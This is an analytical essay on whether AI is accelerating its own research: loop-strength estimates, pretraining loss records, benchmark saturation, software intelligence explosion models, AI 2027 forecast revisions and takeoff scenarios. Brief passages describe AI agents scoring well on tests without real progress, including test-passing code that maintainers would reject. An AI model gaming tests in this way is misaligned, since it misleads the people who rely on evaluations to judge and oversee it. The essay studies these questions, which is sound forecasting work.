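The same calibration put the loop strength at about 0.6, below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Its weakest input was a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold gain would not necessarily push the loop well past the threshold, because the newer models have also gained more points on the index, and the formula divides by the number of points gained.

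A tenfold increase in productivity gives a loop strength above 1 only if it came from fewer than 15 points of improvement. The models behind the original fourfold figure were 16 points ahead of the starting model, and Anthropic's latest models are further ahead. If the total is now 24 points, the loop strength is still about 0.6. If labor is only half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, the loop strength falls to about 0.3.

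The result may be different for the last stretch alone, from fourfold to tenfold, which meets the threshold if it took at most six points. According to dprkay, AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. If a point means roughly the same on both indexes, half a year adds about 14 points, which gives a loop strength of about 0.4 for that stretch. This estimate combines two rough guesses, but it shows that a high speed-up is weaker evidence of a strong loop when the models are improving fast.

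A doubling is also what a loop below the threshold can produce. In the simple model, feedback with a constant strength *s* below 1 eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by:

1 / (1 − *s*)

With a loop strength of 0.56, growth settles at 2.3 times its old rate, and with a strength of 0.67 it would settle at three times. Growth in training compute also makes models more capable, so in practice a weaker loop could be enough. The pace of progress rises and then levels off if the loop is below the threshold, but keeps rising if the loop is above it, even if the company adds no people or chips.

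METR's data so far show one change of slope, and it is unclear whether the new slope is itself getting steeper. A year is a short time in which to find out, especially since a new model family arrived partway through. The assessment therefore makes it much more credible that AI feedback is already large, but it doesn't establish which side of the threshold the feedback is on.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

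On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure and base common safety standards on it.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. When METR fits the trend in other ways, the ratio is between 4 and 10.

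The earlier rate was slow because pretraining had almost stopped improving. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models still got much better, but mainly through post-training and reasoning. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a great deal by GPT-6.2.

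Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model has improved. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. A tokenizer change in 2024 would not explain a break in 2026, but it could make the years before the break look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

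The strongest rival explanation, which doesn't require AI to have sped up the research, is that a backlog of improvements arrived at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the model code-named Spud, which came around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once the company had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all the ideas developed in the meantime and train on computing power that it had been unable to use well. On gw's timeline, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for one or two more large training runs.

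The size of the drop is a partial check on this. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.12 in nine months at the new rate, compared with 0.02 at the old rate. The extra 0.10 is more than four years of progress at the old rate. Two years of delayed research can explain that only if the old rate greatly understated what OpenAI's researchers were learning. That is quite plausible, since their ideas were not reaching the models, and unused computing power would add to the effect.

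If the explanation is a backlog, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out, whereas the fast decline could continue if AI is doing a growing share of the research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. He would be unlikely to describe that as still to come if AI had already caused most of the drop in 2026.

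### Anthropic's curve, and what loss leaves out

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not. The companies use different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

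*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account supports METR's view that bigger training runs did not cause the acceleration. It also slightly lowers Cotra's estimate, because if algorithms already provided 80% of the growth, they have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double total growth, and researchers have to work about five times as fast instead of nine.

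"Algorithmic progress" here includes much more than pretraining. Kaplan points out that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index but barely changed the loss, which describes the base model before reinforcement learning begins. For example, Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By the conversion in the calibration, that 22-point difference is equivalent to about 30 times as much training compute.

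In 2026, conversely, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons at length can check its work and try another approach, so it can solve harder problems without predicting text any better. Both indexes let models use many tokens, so they reflect this skill as well as the strength of the base model.

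On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mainly through better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more through pretraining in 2026. The overall score could then rise at a steady rate while the cause of the improvement changed. METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its main reports, and this one offers only a possible explanation. If it is right, a sevenfold faster decline in loss doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, or even any faster than before.

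### When the tests run out

Measurement is part of the feedback loop because a company keeps a change if a test shows that it helps. When models can pass nearly the whole test, a company can have plenty of chips and ideas but be unable to tell which ideas work. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the current model solves 98% of them. A change that halves the error rate raises the expected score to 99%, but chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. If three tasks have wrong answer keys, even a perfect model scores 97%.

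Evaluators are running out of useful tests of AI's ability to do AI research. According to the LessWrong user wunan, an Anthropic system card described all of the company's evaluations of this ability as close to saturation and gave a median self-reported productivity gain of twofold among heavy users, which wunan suspects was inflated. When a company's tests saturate, it has to rely more on staff opinion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that these capabilities are also getting harder for an outside evaluator to measure.

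An index built from many benchmarks stays useful longer, because harder tests can replace the ones that models have solved. But near the frontier it depends on the few tests that still distinguish the best models, and the choice of those tests can change its slope. Pretraining loss can keep falling long after models have solved every task on a fixed list, but it is not a complete measure, for the reasons Kaplan gives.

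Harder tests are also expensive to calibrate. METR's time horizon compares models with people, which requires paying experts to attempt tasks that take hours or days, and some of the experts fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for these failures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting the failed human attempts made them 28–47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

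Even an accurate test may cover the wrong part of the job. Most of the evidence in METR's assessment comes from tasks with clear answers, and companies train their models heavily on such tasks. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark that only runs the tests counts all of these changes as successes, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

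AI research has the same gap between passing a test and doing useful work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. If research needs both skills, the weaker one increasingly limits progress, just as a step that AI doesn't improve can end a period of rapid growth.

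METR's main estimate partly avoids this problem because it measures the models that came out of the research instead of the agents that helped with it. If poor judgment were holding Anthropic back badly, its models should be improving more slowly. But the index scores those models on well-specified tasks too. If a company's AI agents were good mainly at raising scores on such tasks, its research would look as though it had sped up in general. To tell the difference, METR would need a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks, such as how often customers hand over work without checking it, or how long another company's researchers take to adopt a new method.

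## What the loops imply for takeoff forecasts

Forecasters disagree by years about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. They have much the same evidence but differ mainly in which feedback loops they expect to keep working once AI does most of the research.

### What an explosion would require

The argument for a software-only intelligence explosion has five premises:

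1. AI can do all the work of AI research.
2. Each gain in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down.
3. A shortage of computing power for experiments does not stop progress.
4. Evaluators can still tell better changes from worse ones as AI improves.
5. The limits of better software are far away.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. But they are linked, because AI systems that could do all of AI research would probably also be good at designing stricter tests and experiments that need little compute.

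Whether AI can do all the work depends on the loop through automated experiments. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. The strongest objection is that agents still fail at long, open-ended projects, and running more copies may not help. The copies may also be slow. If each copy needs thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

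The returns to research affect both automated experiments and code search. The main objection to forecasts of a fast takeoff is that steady progress in most fields has historically required more and more researchers.

A shortage of experiments would most hurt the search for new architectures and training methods, because testing them requires training models. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, even unlimited AI labor might only double research output.

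Every loop depends on reliable evaluators, especially the synthetic data loop, where a judge can share the mistakes of the model it judges. Forecasting models usually leave out evaluator reliability. They extrapolate from years in which people noticed misleading scores and replaced the tests, which assumes AI will do this just as well. If it doesn't, a company that runs a thousand times as many experiments will also find many more ways to score well on its tests without making real progress.

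Of the loops, code search depends most on the limits to improvement being far away. Single components, such as kernels, can soon reach their limits, but this is weak evidence about AI software as a whole. As Eth and Davidson argue in their work for Forethought, people were probably just the first animals intelligent enough to do science, so there is no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above our level.

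### Estimating the returns to research

Eth and Davidson measure the returns to software research with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Software here means everything in AI development except chips, and it doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful cognitive work.

Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and *r* is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

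Progress that eventually stalls can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in ten months.

*r* and loop strength have the same threshold of 1, but *r* describes research that AI has fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 0.6 describes research in which people still do much of the work, so an *r* above 1 would not contradict it.

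The best data come from Epoch AI's study of computer vision, which gives an *r* of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for new capabilities and post-training, Eth and Davidson put *r* at roughly 1 to 4 today. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), shows how a middle estimate comes about:

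| Step | *r* |
|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at new scales (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final value of *r* is above 1 only because of judgment calls. The factor of 2, for instance, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives an *r* of 1.02. A factor of 1.5 gives 0.9, and progress would slow down. Whether *r* is above 1 therefore depends on how much more a smarter AI researcher is worth than extra copies of the old one, which nobody has measured well.

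### What moves the simulation

The follow-up then simulates what happens after AI takes over the research. At the start, 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
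| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace doubles when parallel labor doubles, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input allows for people, or AI systems, getting in one another's way. Each doubling of software takes

2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. At the middle values this is 0.97, so each doubling is only about 3% quicker than the last. As software approaches its limits, *r* falls, and progress eventually slows.

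The middle column below gives the simulation's results. The right-hand column shows what the same starting values would give if the initial speed-up simply lasted, with no acceleration and no limits:

| Progress compressed | Simulation | Constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

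The one-year results are almost the same with or without the feedback. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. Any run that starts at six times the normal speed and stays there will make that much progress in one year. The feedback mostly affects how sudden the change is, which is why the four-month results differ so much.

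The initial speed-up therefore affects the one-year results most, and it depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. With the simulation's assumed elasticity of substitution of 1, a simple formula gives a 15-fold speed-up, the product of 2.8-fold from having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5-fold from their thinking 30 times as fast. Researchers' survey estimates ranged from 10- to 28-fold, and Forethought chose a lower middle value to be cautious. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the speed-up could never exceed twofold. Doubling the rate of software progress would only match the old combined rate of software and chip progress, so there would be no explosion.

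The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 operations, and Forethought supposes that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 to train, about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the human brain add another four to ten orders of magnitude. The limits mainly rule out the most extreme outcomes, since 30 years of progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude.

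Including retraining time hardly changes the results. A version in which AI's help builds up gradually raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, but it also uses more generous values for *r* and the limits. Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known takeoff forecast is a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of a single year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 by publication. The group, now the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times:

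| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Explosion most likely in 2027 (Kokotajlo's median 2028) |
| December 2025 | AI automates all coding by late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) or mid-2032 (Eli Lifland's) |
| April 2026 | AI automates all coding by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

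The milestones differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

The December 2025 forecast gave later dates mostly because it modeled the feedback loops better. The original calculation left out diminishing returns, so it implied that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected this and assumed less help from early AI systems, which together moved the forecast date for full coding automation about two years later. Including experiment compute added about another year. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, along with other new estimates, added the remaining two.

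The new model also treats research taste separately from coding. Once AI writes all the code, experiments become the bottleneck, and further acceleration has to come mainly from choosing better ones. In 38% of the simulations, improving taste was enough on its own to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. In the middle case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

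AI progress has been slower than the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted, but faster than many people expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in April 2026 as newer models came out.

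The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added a simple method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo guessed that coders were twice as fast with AI, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these guesses, growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

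METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecast sharply. It implied that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance by November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group now puts the chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress.

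These methods are not fully independent, because several rely on Anthropic's data about its own work. The filtered simulations also assume the 1.7 figure is correct. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI alone would make progress only 1.24 times as fast. Keeping the simulation runs that match 1.24 instead of 1.7 would probably give much later dates.

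### Other readings of the same evidence

Cotra concludes from the METR report that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. Whether the acceleration will compound is disputed. A loop below the threshold can also double the pace of progress, but the pace then levels off.

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the loop's step from better models to more research labor now looks much stronger than he had thought, and the step from research effort to better models looks a little stronger. He changed his mind least about how far extra labor can make up for a shortage of chips. METR's findings count against the view that extra labor barely helps, but they don't rule out a cap on progress at several times today's pace. Davidson considers an explosion more likely than before but thinks it "could still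 go either way".

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A superhuman AI researcher might not lead to superintelligence in other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with later forecasts often dispute this step, because those fields need data that AI research can't supply. METR's evidence covers only AI research, so it shouldn't change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that experiment compute drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but running experiments is a different use of chips from training.

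In March 2026, before most of this evidence appeared, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because more agents bring more repetition and loss. He cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. One piece of evidence for it is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is a weak comparison for AI, since an AI workforce can grow much faster than a population. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. Constant exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Lambert and a forecaster who expects exponential growth could be describing the same trend.

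Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, calculated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026), which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar strength, 0.19, if AI's fourfold help applies only to people's work. But Naam argued partly that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR's report came out six weeks later. In the simple model with constant feedback, a strength of 0.2 can raise the pace of algorithmic progress by at most 25%. If chips and algorithms used to contribute equally, METR's main estimate implies a rise of about 140%, and even the 1.24-fold contribution at the low end of its range implies about 48%, nearly twice what a strength of 0.2 allows.

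The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) takes no firm position on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. It describes limits that better software can't remove, such as the time needed to build factories and run physical experiments. These limits would matter much less to an explosion confined to software.

Past accuracy gives some support to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters, including superforecasters and AI experts, had expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. But a forecaster can correctly predict 18 months of steady growth and still be wrong about whether that growth will become self-reinforcing.

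### When companies share progress

Most of these forecasts follow a single leading company. Burtsev's model shows that such forecasts can miss an acceleration of the whole field, because each company also learns from its rivals. This effect grows with the number of companies. Suppose five companies each have an internal feedback ratio of 0.5, and each gains another 0.15 from every rival. The total for each company is 0.5 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the field accelerates even though no company could do so alone.

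A field this close to the threshold could easily fall below it. If greater secrecy cut each gain from 0.15 to 0.1, the total would be 0.9. If one company stopped its research and the others carried on as before, the total would be 0.95. A pause by a single company could therefore matter more than its share of the research suggests. The effect would be smaller if the remaining companies hired its staff or bought its chips.

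According to Lifland and colleagues, the best Chinese models are roughly four to six months behind the best American ones, so ideas spread quickly. But a follower that only copies the leader's methods does not speed up the leader. To do that, the follower has to find something new, and the leader has to learn of it.

Sharing results would be especially useful if experiment compute were the bottleneck. If five companies secretly test the same 100 ideas, they run 500 experiments when 100 would do. Sharing would free the compute used on the other 400 to test new ideas. But companies have strong commercial reasons not to share results, and most of what they learn from one another probably comes from published papers, released models and people changing jobs.

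### Four scenarios

AI could pass through more than one of these scenarios, for instance accelerating for a year and then running short of chips.

If all the loops hold, software alone could bring three years of progress, and perhaps ten, in a single year. AI would still be best at tasks with checkable answers, but the gap between these and other tasks would narrow as it found algorithms that learn from fewer examples. The earliest sign would be that equal gains in capability keep taking less time, without faster growth in chips or staff. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on the company's capabilities index and have recently gained about 29, so the time to gain ten points has fallen from about eight months to four. If the next ten points took three months and the ten after that took two, the loop would probably be above the threshold. Another big jump from a larger model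 would be much weaker evidence.

If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, progress speeds up when AI takes over the thinking, then levels off. With equal weights on thinking and experiment compute, and an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 0.7, software might improve at most two to five times as fast as today. After that, the pace would depend on new chips. Abilities would become uneven, with prompts, tools and cheaper ways of running models improving quickly while new architectures waited for large test runs. Outsiders could spot this from how companies use their chips. Coding agents have been taking a fast-growing share of OpenAI's research computing. If companies cut the share they give to coding agents while the agents were still improving, that would show they needed experiments more than extra thinking.

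Acceleration could also stay within tasks that a computer can check. Mathematics, programming and kernel design might then advance several times faster, while business, medicine and the choice of research projects moved at about today's pace. This would be the most uneven of the four outcomes, and it resembles the evidence from 2026 so far. AI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication within weeks, but agents given the central questions of two unpublished papers made little headway. A superhuman AI researcher might still emerge if enough of AI research turned out to be checkable, but Tadepalli's doubts about other fields would fully apply. A growing gap between passing tests and doing acceptable work would point to this outcome. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written code that passed tests. If agents passed more tests but that share stayed the same, the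 gains would be narrow.

Software progress might instead stall, and further gains would then depend on better chips and on revenue to buy more of them. Without better algorithms, effective compute would grow about 3.75-fold a year instead of 11-fold, which is a little over half the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If spending also stopped growing, better chips alone would raise effective compute 1.5-fold a year, about a sixth of the old pace. Models' abilities would probably stay about as uneven as they are now, since a larger pretraining run tends to improve many of them at once. The first sign of a stall would be that models trained with the same amount of compute stopped improving from one year to the next. So far the opposite has happened at Anthropic, whose models have improved faster than before without faster growth in training compute.
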